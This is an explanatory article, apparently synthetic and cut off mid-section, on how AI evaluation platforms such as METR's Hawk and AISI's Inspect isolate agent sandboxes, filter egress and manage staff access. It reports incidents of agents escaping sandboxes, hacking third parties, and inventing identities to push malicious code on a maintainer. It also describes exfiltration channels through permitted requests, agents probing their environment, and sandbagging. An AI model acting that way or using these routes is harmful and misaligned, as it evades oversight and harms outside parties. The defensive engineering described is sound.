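# Remote access, logging and revocation on platforms that evaluate AI models

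## The people, machines and connections in an evaluation platform

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Many evaluations now give the model a computer and a task to carry out on it, such as repairing a program or finding a protected file on a simulated company network. A model that works this way, issuing commands and reading the results over many steps, acts as an agent. Organisations that test agents at scale use an evaluation platform, a cloud system that starts the test runs, holds the credentials for calling the models and stores the results. The platform must give staff the access they need for their work while preventing the models from getting outside it.

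Much of the public detail about such platforms comes from two organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable models and maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for writing and running evaluations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a California nonprofit that studies how far AI systems can act on their own and what catastrophic risks follow. METR develops Hawk, a platform that runs Inspect evaluations on Amazon's cloud (AWS). It publishes Hawk's code and a manual detailed enough to cover individual network rules.

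### One run from launch to score

To start a run, an engineer writes a short text file listing tasks, models and the agent programs that drive the models. Hawk runs every combination. The minimal example in METR's *Running Evaluations* pairs a set of Python exercises with one small OpenAI model and stops after a single sample, meaning one problem from the set. The engineer submits the file from the command line. According to METR's *Architecture*, Hawk's API server checks the engineer's login and the file's contents, then starts a runner, the trusted program that conducts the test. The runner installs the software the tasks need and starts a sandbox for each sample. Each sandbox is an isolated container or virtual machine where the model's commands will run.

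The runner then sends the task description to the model through Middleman, Hawk's proxy for model calls, which holds the keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. The model might reply with a shell command. The runner passes the command into the sandbox, collects the output and sends it back to the model, which may reply with another command. The exchange continues until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a limit on time or messages. A scorer, code that comes with the task, then grades the result. Inspect writes the log to S3, Amazon's file storage, and a background job copies the results into a database.

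The model usually runs on its developer's servers and never inside the sandbox, which receives only the model's commands. People say a model has escaped when its commands reach something outside the sandbox, usually while the runner keeps sending each new command into the sandbox.

AISI designed Inspect around this separation. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents as a security feature. METR draws its trust boundary in the same place. A trust boundary separates the components that operators rely on from those they assume to be hostile or compromised. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* puts the runner on the trusted side, where it makes all the model calls using a short-lived token. The sandbox is on the untrusted side and has neither a model key nor the address of the model proxy. Hawk rejects any run file that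 tries to set a key. Other platforms also isolate each problem. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration* describes evaluation software that gives every problem a container with its own files, network and processes.

The trusted side has weak points, though. The runner has open internet access because it must reach the model proxy and install packages, and it handles whatever text and files come out of the sandbox. AISI identifies a future risk that a sandboxed agent could use an injection attack to try to reach Inspect's own Python code. A task author can also run work outside the sandbox by accident because, as AISI's *Sandboxing* warns, giving a task a sandbox does not move the task's tools into it. Tool code runs as part of the evaluation process, next to the runner, and only the work it requests through the sandbox interface happens in the container. That interface is small. AISI's *Sandboxes*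 describes core methods for running a command, writing a file and reading a file, plus an optional method that gives a person the means to log in. By default, Inspect caps command output at 10 megabytes and file reads at 100 megabytes to guard against runaway output.

### Networks, permissions and kernels

Hawk runs in an organisation's own AWS account, where a first installation creates roughly 460 cloud resources, according to METR's *Deploying Hawk on AWS*. Most access-control terms concern only a few of these resources.

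A virtual private cloud (VPC) is a private network inside the provider's data centres. Its machines have addresses that do not work from the public internet. A subnet is a part of that network to which an operator can attach separate rules. A port is a number that identifies which program on a machine a connection is for. Secure websites use port 443, and SSH, the standard protocol for opening a command line on a distant machine, normally uses port 22. A firewall rule permits or refuses connections according to their direction, address and port. METR's *Security* describes an optional program in Hawk that copies staff accounts from the identity company Okta. The program runs in subnets with no inbound rules, and its firewall group permits secure web connections to only five destinations.

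Machines with private addresses can reach the internet through a NAT gateway, which forwards their outgoing connections under a public address and passes the replies back. Outsiders cannot start a connection through it. All Hawk sandboxes with internet access use the same gateway, so a website owner who notices odd traffic sees one address for the whole installation and cannot tell which run the traffic came from.

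Firewall rules control where traffic may go, while identity and access management (IAM) controls what a caller may do once it arrives, such as read a folder of logs. Both matter at the instance metadata address, 169.254.169.254, where a program on a cloud machine can fetch facts about the machine, often including temporary credentials that carry the machine's IAM permissions. Any program that can reach the address can use those permissions, which is why Hawk's Kubernetes sandboxes cannot reach it, whatever the task's settings.

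Kubernetes is software that starts containers across a group of machines, called nodes, and replaces containers that crash. The smallest unit it starts is a pod, which is one or more containers sharing a network address. Sandboxes from different runs share nodes, so the isolation between a sandbox and its node matters a good deal.

How well a sandbox contains an agent depends mostly on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs call whenever they open a file or send data. Code that takes over a kernel controls everything running on it, so METR's *Isolation Levels* sorts sandboxes by which kernel handles the agent's calls. A container is a group of processes with its own files and its own view of the system, but its calls go to the node's real kernel, so a single kernel flaw may be enough to reach neighbouring sandboxes. gVisor places a substitute kernel, which is an ordinary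 program on the node, between the agent and the real kernel, so an attack written for the real kernel hits the substitute instead. A microVM is a pared-down virtual machine with its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel controls only the virtual machine.

Hawk's standard level, the default unless an operator changes it, usually means a plain container. Engineers can get a hardened sandbox by requesting the strict level or naming the type they want, but only after an operator has installed gVisor or one of the two microVM options, Kata and Nitro. gVisor imitates some controls that a container locks. These imitations appear writable from inside the sandbox, but writing to them never touches the node, so someone who probes gVisor may wrongly conclude that it is weaker than a container. METR advises scoring a breakout test by whether the agent reached the host, regardless of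 how dangerous the visible interfaces look.

### Who connects, and why

Engineers connect most often. They submit runs, follow the logs and read transcripts in a web viewer. They can also attach to a run in progress through a relay, which Hawk includes by default, and approve or reject an agent's actions as they come up. METR lets them do this from a phone. The group is small. METR had about 30 staff in August 2025, the date its *System and Organization Controls Report* covers. At that time, authorised users could open the platform's web pages only while connected to the organisation's VPN.

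Human test-takers connect to set a baseline score for comparison with a model's score. The comparison is fair only if the person and the model face the same conditions, so AISI's *Human Agent* gives the test-taker the same problem, sandbox and scorer as the model. The test-taker logs in to the container and types a command to submit an answer or stop the clock. Inspect records the terminal session by default. Unlike model runs, human baselines require a way for a person to log in to the sandbox itself, which on Hawk means an open SSH port.

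Outside evaluators, such as METR, are a less obvious group. AI companies give METR access to unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, and reasoning text that ordinary customers never see (METR, 2026). METR calls those models from its own platform, so the companies' secrets are only as safe as METR's logins and storage. METR keeps this material behind internal barriers that most of its less sensitive work does not need.

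Programs make the remaining connections. The runner connects to the model proxy, the log storage, package indexes and the sandboxes. The model's commands connect to whatever the task requires and the rules permit, which might be a package index, a practice target in a neighbouring container, or nothing.

### People in, traffic out, and the channel in between

"Network access" is a confusing phrase on these platforms, because it can refer to any of three kinds of connection.

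People's connections into a machine are ingress, such as an engineer's browser opening the web viewer or a test-taker's SSH session. Traffic leaving the sandbox is egress, and it starts with a command the model has issued, such as a download. Hawk blocks nearly all egress from the sandbox unless someone opts in.

The management channel is the one that newcomers tend to miss. The runner has to start commands in a sandbox and move files in and out, and it must be able to do so even when the sandbox has no network whatever. Hawk normally does it through the Kubernetes API, the control service of the cluster. The runner asks that service to start a process in a particular container, and Kubernetes starts it from the node's side, so nothing crosses the sandbox's own network. METR notes that the network policy does not touch this path. An engineer who sees commands still running in a supposedly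 isolated sandbox has not found a hole in the isolation. (There is one exception. In a Nitro microVM that has a network card, a small program inside the sandbox listens on a port for the runner's commands, and a network policy admits the runner's part of the cluster to that port. There the management channel really is inbound network traffic.)

Each kind of connection starts in a different place and takes a different route, so a rule that blocks one usually doesn't affect the others. For example, commands running in a sandbox that nobody can log in to can still upload a file or fetch instructions from a web page if the egress rules allow it. The replies need no inbound rule, because the firewall treats a reply as part of the connection that prompted it.

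Closing egress does not isolate a container completely. The output of every command still travels to the runner, on to the model's provider and into the log. Task authors sometimes deliberately connect an isolated container to the agent over the management channel, through a trusted relay. Tool code that runs beside the runner also keeps its internet access, so cutting a container's network does not affect Inspect's web search tool, as AISI points out. METR acknowledges that a human test-taker with a shell can bridge an isolated sandbox to their own computer regardless of the network policy, and accepts this for people it has chosen to trust with a shell.

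The management channel must stay open during a run because the runner needs it to act in the sandbox and score the result, but an operator can control who uses it. Hawk prevents the sandbox from reaching the Kubernetes API, even when a task has full internet access, because a command that reached the API with working credentials might be able to start processes in other containers.

### Outsiders getting in and models getting out

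In March 2026 a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine, outside the main platform, behind a Google login. A flaw in the machine's dashboard silently switched the login off. An attacker got in, asked an agent for its model key and received it. The attacker also added an SSH key to be able to return, and over three weeks used up about $600,000 in model credits that the model's developer had given METR. In May another group tried stolen passwords, scanned newly launched services and sent phishing messages to staff, possibly to gain access to frontier models. METR found no sign that this group obtained any non-public data.

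The March theft worked because the agent and the key were in the same place. If the agent's commands had been running in a Hawk sandbox, the sandbox would have contained no provider key to reveal. The trust boundary would not have prevented all misuse, because an intruder who controlled the agent could still have run up a bill through the runner.

The other threat is a capable model whose commands reach people or systems that nobody meant it to touch. In July 2026 OpenAI's evaluation agents intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Tailscale (2026), the VPN company, an agent escaped its sandbox during the intrusion. A model can also do harm without escaping. The same month AISI ran a cyber security challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts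 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst sequence an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, and none tried to break out of the sandbox.

It is unclear how common this is. AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, with the developers' misuse filters switched off and some task instructions wrong. METR reported in August 2026 that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

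AISI's sandboxing toolkit, released in August 2025, includes a protocol that classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools a model gets and whether it can execute code. Host isolation stops a model from escaping to, or compromising, the machine that runs the sandbox, and includes the choice between a container, gVisor and a microVM. Network isolation controls what the model can contact, including the internet. Evaluators choose a position on each axis to suit the test, since a model attacking a practice network needs much more containment than one that only answers questions.

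The toolkit consists of three plugins for Inspect. The first uses Docker Compose, a common tool for running a few containers on a single machine, and is the easiest to start with. The second uses Kubernetes and is for larger, more complicated environments. The third uses Proxmox, which runs full virtual machines, and is for high-risk tests. AISI helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the plugins. At the time, AISI worried mainly that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, although it was already running tests of deliberate escape.

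Strength on one axis does not make up for weakness on another, as the July 2026 runs showed. AISI had put the agents in virtual machines, and the host isolation held. But AISI had deliberately left the network open, as had been common practice for such tests, and all of the problems occurred through it. AISI has since said that internet access will no longer be a default in its cyber tests and that staff will have to justify granting it.

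## What a sandbox may reach on the network

A machine's network exposure is the set of destinations it can reach. People often describe it loosely, with phrases such as "no public address" or "no direct internet", which rule out less than they seem to.

If a machine has no public address, outsiders cannot start a connection to it, but it may still be able to reach the internet. For example, AWS defines a private subnet as one with no direct route to the internet, but machines in it can reach public websites once an operator adds a NAT gateway.

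"No direct internet" means only that an intermediary sits between the sandbox and the internet, so the sandbox's exposure depends on what the intermediary lets through. A NAT gateway with no other rules forwards connections to any public address. An egress proxy, a server outside the sandbox that carries its outbound requests, can forward a few of them and refuse the rest.

A machine with no route out has the smallest exposure. AWS calls a subnet isolated if it has no routes to anything outside its own private network, but machines in an isolated subnet can still reach one another. On an evaluation platform, those machines may include a results database.

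Hardening a sandbox in other ways can easily leave open what it may reach on the network. Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox*, a guide to an early version of that software, runs untrusted code behind gVisor and avoids public IP addresses, but its sample template contains no rule about outbound traffic. Someone who followed the guide would have a stronger kernel boundary but would still need to find out what the sandbox could contact.

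### Deny by default

According to METR, by default a Hawk sandbox can reach only the cluster's DNS service, which turns host names into addresses, and the other containers in the same sample, such as a practice target. Someone has to enable access to anything else.

This default makes mistakes easier to notice. If an engineer forgets to grant access, the task cannot download its packages and somebody notices, whereas if the network were open by default, a forgotten restriction might go unnoticed until an agent used the access. AISI's cyber tests had an open network until the July 2026 incidents. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, said in August that this surprised him more than anything else in AISI's account. He found the attacks on real targets unsurprising, given the open network and the disabled misuse filters.

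Hawk enforces its rules with Cilium, Kubernetes networking software that works outside the sandbox. Agents often have root, the account with full control of a system, so they could rewrite any firewall rules stored inside the sandbox. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training platform that keeps its outbound traffic rules in an outside proxy and a Kubernetes network policy for this reason, since its agents share a root shell. The platform also treats checks run inside the sandbox as unreliable, because an agent could replace the checking tools with versions that hide its changes. A connection test from inside a sandbox is therefore better evidence before the agent starts work than after.

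These rules apply to Hawk's Kubernetes sandboxes, which production installations use. An engineer who runs the same task in Docker on a laptop gets Docker's network rules, and METR tells operators to check the isolation themselves before relying on EC2, Modal or another provider. Harbor is another framework that runs agents on tasks, and its *Network Policy* manual describes a similar problem on some Macs. If Harbor detects that the kernel under the containers lacks a feature the firewall needs, it rejects its no-network and allowlist modes before the run. If it can't detect this, the firewall rules fail to load and the container that applies them stops at startup.

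### Who may open the network

Hawk has two isolation levels, and for network purposes they differ mainly in who makes the decision.

At the standard level, the task's author decides what the sandbox can reach and writes the network settings into the Docker Compose file that defines the task's containers. Setting one container's network mode to "bridge" opens the whole internet to every container in the sandbox except those set to "none". An author might use "none" for a container with hidden tests or reference answers, because it also cuts that container off from DNS and the other containers. Authors can also put containers on an internal network, where they can reach each other but not the internet, or list particular hosts in a separate Kubernetes file.

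Hawk rejects combinations of network settings that it cannot enforce. For example, an author might give one container internet access and expect another, on an internal network, to stay offline. Hawk grants internet access to the whole sandbox, so it rejects the file instead of silently putting the second container online.

The standard level poses a difficulty because the people who run tasks often did not write them. An evaluator who runs a collection of tasks by several authors accepts each author's network decisions, possibly without having read them.

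At the strict level, the run's owner decides in the run file what a sandbox may reach. A task cannot add to what that file allows. If the file allows no internet access and a task requests it, Hawk rejects the run as it starts. METR warns that when the run file does name hosts, its list replaces the task's own, and Hawk silently drops any of the task's hosts that are not on the new list. Connections to those hosts then fail inside the samples, so a low score may be the result of a forgotten host.

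Tasks in one run can have different levels, but a task's entry in the run file can only set a stricter level than the run's. The strict level also removes privileges from the containers and requires a hardened runtime. If Hawk cannot apply one of these controls, it does not run the task.

An operator can make strict the default for a whole installation. Human baselines still use standard, because strict closes the port that test-takers use to log in. A person could therefore have looser network rules than the model, which makes the comparison between them a little less even.

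### Addresses that stay closed

Some destinations stay closed at both levels, even to a task with access to the whole internet. Hawk blocks the metadata address; 169.254.170.23, where programs on Amazon's Kubernetes service can collect cloud credentials; and the main subnet of the private network, where the platform's own services have their addresses. The block covers every pod in a sandbox namespace, the section of the cluster that holds a run's sandboxes. Changing a pod's labels does not exempt it.

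Network rules only stop traffic that crosses the network, so they cannot block some metadata requests in Nitro microVMs. According to METR, the virtual machine itself answers requests about its region and zone, and these never reach Cilium. Hawk's runner attaches a separate policy that denies these requests. Runner images from before Hawk supported Nitro do not add that policy, and Hawk does not catch every case where an old runner is used with a Nitro sandbox. The leak would be small because the sandbox's account has no cloud credentials to collect.

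A sandbox cannot reach other samples' containers. It may connect only to containers in its own sample and, if someone has granted it access, the outside world. Without this separation, two agents working on the same problem could exchange answers, or an agent attacking a practice network could end up in someone else's test.

Cilium applies this rule where the connection starts. METR warns operators not to assume that anything apart from these rules keeps a sandbox from reaching other programs in the cluster. It also acknowledges that a compromised runner with permission to write to its namespace could change the network policies. So the rules protect against commands run in the sandbox, but much less against a malicious task package, because its code runs inside the runner.

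Hawk doesn't yet test a sandbox for escape routes before a cyber evaluation. METR advises engineers to read the final network settings themselves before a sensitive run, and to look especially for unintended access to the whole internet.

### Sandboxes with no network card

Firewall rules can contain mistakes, and Hawk can remove much of that risk for some sandboxes by starting the virtual machine without a network card. It does this by default for a strict sandbox on Nitro that uses no network, with a few exceptions, such as tasks that check a container's health over the network. The sandbox remains usable because the runner's commands arrive over the management channel.

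The virtual machine still has one link to its node, called a vsock, which does not use the network. A filter on system calls normally stops programs in the sandbox from opening it. METR notes that the filter is weaker in virtual machines that also run 32-bit programs, which ordinary Nitro sandboxes don't run by default.

A sandbox with no network card can still reach other hosts if an operator turns on a setting that sends its requests through the node to the egress proxy. The sandbox can then reach any host named in the run file. Kata's "lockdown" network mode is similar, with no card and a relay to a proxy outside the virtual machine. Assessing a sandbox's exposure therefore requires checking the proxy's rules as well as the sandbox's hardware.

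### How the egress proxy decides

Many tasks need access to a few outside hosts. An allowlist specifies the only destinations a machine may contact, and the simplest kind lists host names. Such a list still permits a lot, because a host that offers downloads may also accept uploads.

A web request has a host, a path and a method, such as GET, which retrieves a page or file, or POST, which sends data. HTTPS encrypts the path and the method, so a filter that doesn't decrypt traffic can usually check only the host. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes a firewall for AI agents with this limit, and an optional setting that decrypts traffic so the firewall can filter by path.

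Hawk's egress proxy opens the traffic as a matter of course when a run names hosts. Hawk starts one proxy for each sample, outside the sandbox, and gives the sandbox's containers a certificate for an authority created for that sample. Programs that use the certificate accept an encrypted connection to the proxy. The proxy reads the request, checks it and makes a second encrypted connection to the real host. (Programs that ignore the proxy settings reach none of the named hosts.)

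The requested host must match an allowed host exactly. Allowing only hf.co, a short address for Hugging Face, blocks two other hosts that Hugging Face downloads need. Hawk rejects wildcards such as *.example.com in a strict run, whereas Harbor accepts them in environments that support them. The proxy also checks the IP address that a permitted name resolves to, and does not connect if the address is private or in the range that includes the metadata service. Without this check, a permitted name that resolved to an internal address could give the sandbox a route through the proxy to systems that the network rules block.

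For an ordinary named host, the proxy accepts only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, with at most one byte of attached data. Copying a Git repository also involves a POST, so on github.com, gitlab.com and bitbucket.org the proxy accepts the POST requests that a clone or fetch makes but refuses those that a push makes. An agent can therefore copy a public repository but cannot send commits back.

Anything else needs a request rule, which METR's *Eval Set Config Reference* defines as a host, the permitted methods, the paths and, if required, a credential. The proxy checks these rules in order, before the list of named hosts, and applies the first match. It simplifies each path before comparing it, so that a request cannot use a path that starts in a permitted folder to reach a forbidden one.

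The proxy's protections apply only to strict sandboxes. The proxy is on by default once an operator has installed gVisor or Nitro, but if the operator turns it off, a sandbox can send any kind of request to a named host. A run whose file allows the whole internet usually bypasses the proxy, so the method rules don't apply and the proxy doesn't log the requests. Kata's two restricted networks use their own proxy, which admits hosts by name but can let an agent upload a file to a package index. On those networks, GitHub is the only host that METR lists as blocking outgoing data, and the block only means that an agent can clone a repository but can't push to it.

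### Keeping the password outside

Access to a private repository requires a password or token. If the sandbox held this secret, the agent could read it, print it into a transcript or use it for something else. Hawk's proxy instead adds the secret after the request has left the sandbox. The run's owner supplies the secret at launch and names it in a request rule. The proxy then attaches it to each HTTPS request that the rule allows, replacing whatever the sandbox put in the same header.

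The secret is still held in the proxy, in the cluster's stored secrets and in the runner. On gVisor, the proxy shares nodes with sandboxes from other runs, so an agent that broke out of its sandbox and took over a node could read the credentials of proxies there. On Nitro, Hawk places the proxies on nodes that take no sandboxes, so an agent that took over a sandbox's node would not find the credentials on it. The agent could still send requests through the proxies used by the samples running on that node.

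An agent can also misuse a credential it never sees. It can make any request the rule permits, as often as it likes, and the host will treat each one as authorised. If a permitted path returns a copy of the request's headers, the agent will receive the secret in the reply. Hawk therefore requires a rule with a credential to list its paths, and METR advises using a read-only token to clone a repository.

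A rule also does not limit the agent to one account. The proxy replaces one particular header, but some services accept a key in a different header or in the URL, so an agent that found a second key could send it that way. For example, METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* explains that a Hawk sandbox holding another Middleman token could use it on some of the model proxy's routes if the operator has enabled a second token header.

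Middleman protects the model providers' keys in a similar way. Administrators can edit the address where it sends a model's requests, so a careless or malicious edit might send a key to the wrong server. Before sending a key, Middleman checks a separate deployment setting that lists the hosts allowed to receive it.

### A worked example

Suppose that a task asks an agent to repair a Python program. The agent has to install public packages and copy one private repository from GitLab, a code-hosting service. Python's installer needs two hosts, because pypi.org holds the index and files.pythonhosted.org holds the files. With invented names for the group, the repository and the secret, the network part of the run file is:

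```yaml
isolation:
  level: strict
  allow_domains: [pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org]
  allow_requests:
    - host: gitlab.com
      methods: [GET]
      paths: ["/example-group/repair-task.git/info/refs"]
      credential: GITLAB_READ
      credential_scheme: basic
    - host: gitlab.com
      methods: [POST]
      paths: ["/example-group/repair-task.git/git-upload-pack"]
      credential: GITLAB_READ
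      credential_scheme: basic
runner:
  secrets:
    - name: GITLAB_READ
```

The secret holds a username and a GitLab token that can only read repositories. The file contains the secret's name and not its value. Git asks for two paths during a clone: the first lists the repository's branches and versions, and the second delivers the contents. (Despite its name, git-upload-pack is the download, because Git names it from the server's side.)

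The agent first installs a package, and the installer sends a GET request to files.pythonhosted.org. Neither request rule applies to that host, so the proxy checks the named hosts, finds an exact match and a permitted method, and forwards the request.

Next the agent clones the repository. After the opening GET, Git sends a POST to the git-upload-pack path. The first rule covers a different method and path, but the second matches. The proxy adds the username and token to the authorisation header and forwards the request, so the sandbox never holds the token. GitLab then returns the files.

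The agent then tries to send a results file to pypi.org in a POST request. The host is on the list, but the proxy allows only read methods for named hosts, so it refuses the request.

Finally, the agent tries to push its repaired code back to GitLab. Git sends the commits in a POST request to a path ending in git-receive-pack. No rule covers that path, and gitlab.com is not among the named hosts, so the proxy blocks this request too.

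The token should be read-only even though the proxy refuses pushed commits. Git begins a push with a GET to the same info/refs path that it uses for a clone, and only the query, the part of the address after the question mark, differs. Hawk's path rules don't cover the query, so the proxy can pass this opening request with the token attached. GitLab then has to reject the request on the grounds that the token is read-only.

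The absence of gitlab.com from the list of named hosts also matters. If the owner had added it, the general permission would have applied to requests that matched neither rule. The agent still could not have pushed, but it could have cloned any public repository on the site.

### What an allowlist cannot stop

An agent can send data out in a GET request by putting text into the path, the query or a header, and the host receives it whether or not the page exists. If a server accepts addresses 2,000 characters long and each character carries six bits, one address can hold 1,500 bytes, and about 670 such requests would carry a megabyte. METR says that the proxy's method rule does not limit data sent this way.

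The risk of allowing a domain depends on who can read the data sent to it. Text hidden in requests to the Python package index would normally end up in the index's server logs, which an outsider would have trouble reading. A site that publishes what its visitors submit is a much better channel for leaking data. Docker's own agent sandboxes filter traffic by domain and do not inspect its content. Docker gives github.com as an example of a host that is too broad. Users put their own material there, so an agent could use it to carry data out. Docker also warns about domain fronting, in which a sender disguises traffic to one site as traffic to a permitted one.

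Replies also bring data into the sandbox. A permitted package or web page may contain instructions written to manipulate an agent, and an allowlist of hosts cannot detect them.

A GET to a permitted host could also start a job, delete a record or make the server fetch another address. By convention a GET only reads, but web developers don't have to follow that convention. Some servers also let a header override the method, so a request that looks like a read is handled as something else. Hawk's proxy removes the common override headers, but it cannot check what each host does with a plain GET.

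A permitted host that fetches other addresses on request creates an indirect network path, through which the sandbox can reach addresses it cannot contact directly. A package mirror provided such a path in the July 2026 OpenAI incident. Permitted address ranges can create the same problem. METR points out that if a range contains a load balancer shared by many websites, the sandbox can reach the websites behind it.

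The allowlist still has some use. In AISI's July tests, a list that allowed only read requests to download hosts would have let the agents fetch some of the tools they needed. It would also have blocked most of what the worst run required, because creating accounts and submitting code normally involve sending data. Writing the list is the harder part, because an agent solving an open-ended cyber problem may legitimately need a tool that nobody predicted.

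### Tools that the model's provider runs

An agent may also have internet access that bypasses the sandbox. Several AI companies offer web search, web page retrieval and code execution on their own servers. When a model uses one of these tools, the provider makes the connection instead of the sandbox, so Cilium and the egress proxy cannot block it. METR recommends treating such a tool as a grant of network access and leaving it off in high-risk evaluations, unless the evaluation is testing the tool itself.

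An evaluator can turn on a model provider's built-in web search without intending to. AISI's *inspect ai.tool* explains that Inspect's web search tool uses the providers' built-in search by default when the task's author has not chosen an external search service. AISI's *Standard Tools* adds that the built-in search for Grok, xAI's model, needs no key beyond the one for the model. The task's author can limit that search to certain domains, but the limit is a parameter of xAI's tool, so the evaluator depends on xAI to enforce it.

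Similar tools can fall under different rules even in one product. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* covers a version of its Claude desktop application that uses other companies' model services. In that version, the inference provider (the company running the model) carries out searches, while the sandbox's allowlist controls which individual pages can be retrieved. Removing a site from the allowlist would stop the application from opening its pages directly, but the provider could still return them in search results.

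Hawk can refuse these tools, but only if an operator turns on the restriction. It then applies to runs that are strict as a whole and use restricted credentials, meaning a token issued for that run instead of the launching user's own. For those runs, Middleman rejects requests for the provider's web search or page retrieval, and for code execution with network access. It also rejects requests that refer to an image or file by its web address, because the provider's servers might fetch it. Images sent inside the request still work.

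The run's owner can lift the restriction with a separate setting. Adding hosts to the allowlist does not affect the restriction, because the list does not apply to the provider's servers. An owner cannot restrict only one task in a mixed run, because all tasks in a run share one Middleman token.

### What an agent can learn without getting out

Network rules limit what an agent can contact, but they do much less to limit what it can work out from the machine it is on. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports a 2026 experiment on this with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

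AISI put OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and asked the agent to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first the sandbox had no outside network access except through internal proxies that let the agent call language models. After each round, AISI removed or disguised some of what the agent had used and asked again.

The agent identified AISI by name and inferred the full name of an employee operating it. It identified the cloud provider and the hardware, and worked out how the platform routed and authenticated calls to models. It reconstructed an accurate timeline of AISI's research themes from the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models. Despite the added protections, the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

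AISI had asked the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows what the agent could find, not how often an agent would look during an ordinary task. It also covered only one agent on one platform. Some of the findings may not carry over to Hawk, where the program that calls the model runs outside the sandbox and the sandbox does not hold the model proxy's address. The experiment is still good evidence that an agent can learn about its surroundings from inside a closed network.

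What an agent learns can affect both security and the test results. It might include an employee's name or details of the internal systems in a permitted request to an outside service, either on its own initiative or because it followed instructions on a web page. An agent that recognises that it is being evaluated may also behave differently from how it would in real use. AISI is particularly concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to appear less capable.

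Hawk has a few measures that limit what models and callers can learn. When Middleman refuses a provider-run tool, the error names the rejected item but does not mention the strict level or the setting that would allow it, because the model under test may read the message. Middleman also gives the same answer for a model that does not exist and one that the caller may not use, so nobody can discover secret models by guessing their names.

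Removing every clue that an agent is being tested is probably impossible. AISI points out that a bare environment is itself a clue, since real computers accumulate files, users and history. The controls can also leave clues. A strict Hawk sandbox with named hosts contains proxy settings and an unusual certificate, and an agent that tries to push to GitHub can discover that it can read from the site but not write to it.

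## How people reach the machines through jump hosts, VPNs and session brokers

Most machines on an evaluation platform have no public address, so staff cannot connect to them directly from home. But an engineer may need to read a log on a stuck node, query the results database or watch an agent run. Platforms give staff access through a jump host, a VPN or a session broker, and often through more than one.

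A jump host, also called a bastion, is a hardened server through which people log in to machines on a private network. VPN-style access puts a person's computer on the private network, so it can use any permitted port and protocol. A session broker is a service that checks a person's identity and relays one session to one machine, without joining their computer to the network.

Suppose an engineer wants a command line on a build machine, a private server that assembles software for the platform. The login takes a different route in each design.

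### SSH through a jump host

The jump host accepts SSH connections from outside on port 22, and the build machine's firewall accepts SSH only from the jump host. With a modern SSH client, the engineer can connect to the build machine with one command, `ssh -J jump-host build-machine`.

The client connects to the jump host, which checks that the engineer holds a private key matching a public key on its list. The client then asks the jump host to open a connection to port 22 on the build machine. It starts a second SSH login inside that connection, and the build machine checks the engineer's key against its own list before opening a shell. An administrator has to keep both lists up to date.

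The inner login is encrypted all the way from the laptop to the build machine, so the jump host can forward the session but not read it. Some people instead log in to the jump host and run SSH again from its prompt. The jump host then decrypts everything they type, and they may leave a private key on it for convenience. An intruder who controlled the jump host could read those sessions and copy any key left there.

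Besides providing a command line, SSH can copy files and forward ports. Forwarding links a port on the engineer's laptop to one on a machine behind the jump host, so a database program on the laptop can reach a database on that machine by connecting to the local port. Unless an administrator restricts forwarding, the jump host will connect to anything its network rules allow.

A common argument against jump hosts appears in Barking Iguana's *How to Replace SSH Bastions With Session Manager*, a blog post written partly with a language model and oddly dated August 2027. It imagines a company with 200 private machines, three jump hosts and one SSH key that the whole team shares and changes every quarter. Nobody can tell which engineer logged in, and a leaked key opens all 200 machines. The company could fix most of that by giving each engineer their own key. It would still have a port for attackers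 to probe and three exposed servers to patch, because those problems come from using jump hosts at all.

According to METR's *Configuration Reference*, the load balancer that passes connections to Hawk's jump host has no setting to limit which addresses may connect. Anyone on the internet can therefore try to log in, but they need a key that the jump host accepts.

### A VPN, with Tailscale as the modern case

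In a traditional VPN, the user's laptop opens an encrypted tunnel to a gateway at the edge of the private network, and the gateway carries all the traffic. Tailscale builds its VPN on WireGuard, an open protocol that needs no gateway. Each WireGuard device has a private key and a list of other devices' public keys and the network addresses each may use. It drops packets from any device whose key is not on the list.

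WireGuard cannot distribute these lists or identify users. In a network of 50 devices, each would need an entry for the 49 others, and somebody would have to update every list whenever a laptop was replaced. AI Engineer (2026), a conference, describes the identity layer that Tailscale adds. A connection can belong to a logged-in user, a group such as the engineering department, or a tagged program such as an automated code reviewer.

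Tailscale runs a coordination server that distributes public keys and access rules. When the engineer installs Tailscale, the laptop generates a key pair, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the coordination server. The engineer signs in on the organisation's usual login page, and the server links the laptop's key to that account. The server then sends the laptop the public keys and current addresses of the devices the laptop may contact. It also sends the build machine the laptop's public key and a filter that limits which of the machine's ports the laptop can reach.

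The engineer can now run an ordinary SSH command. The laptop encrypts each packet for the build machine, which checks the sender's key, applies the filter and passes the packet to its SSH server. That server normally also checks the engineer's SSH key, as it would without a VPN.

The engineer's traffic usually goes directly between the two devices, even if both are behind firewalls that block unexpected connections. Tailscale has both devices send packets outwards at about the same time, so that each firewall treats the other device's packets as replies. If this fails, the devices send their traffic through a relay, which forwards the encrypted packets but cannot decrypt them. In both cases, the traffic never passes through the coordination server, and the build machine needs no port open to the internet, although its SSH server still listens for connections from the VPN.

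If the coordination server went down, devices that already had each other's keys could keep communicating, but nobody could add a laptop or change a rule. An intruder taking control of the server would be more serious, because they could add their own device. Tailscale's optional Tailnet Lock feature makes devices reject any new key unless a device the organisation already trusts has signed it.

Administrators write the access rules in one policy file. This rule lets a group of engineers use SSH on the build machines and nothing else:

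```json
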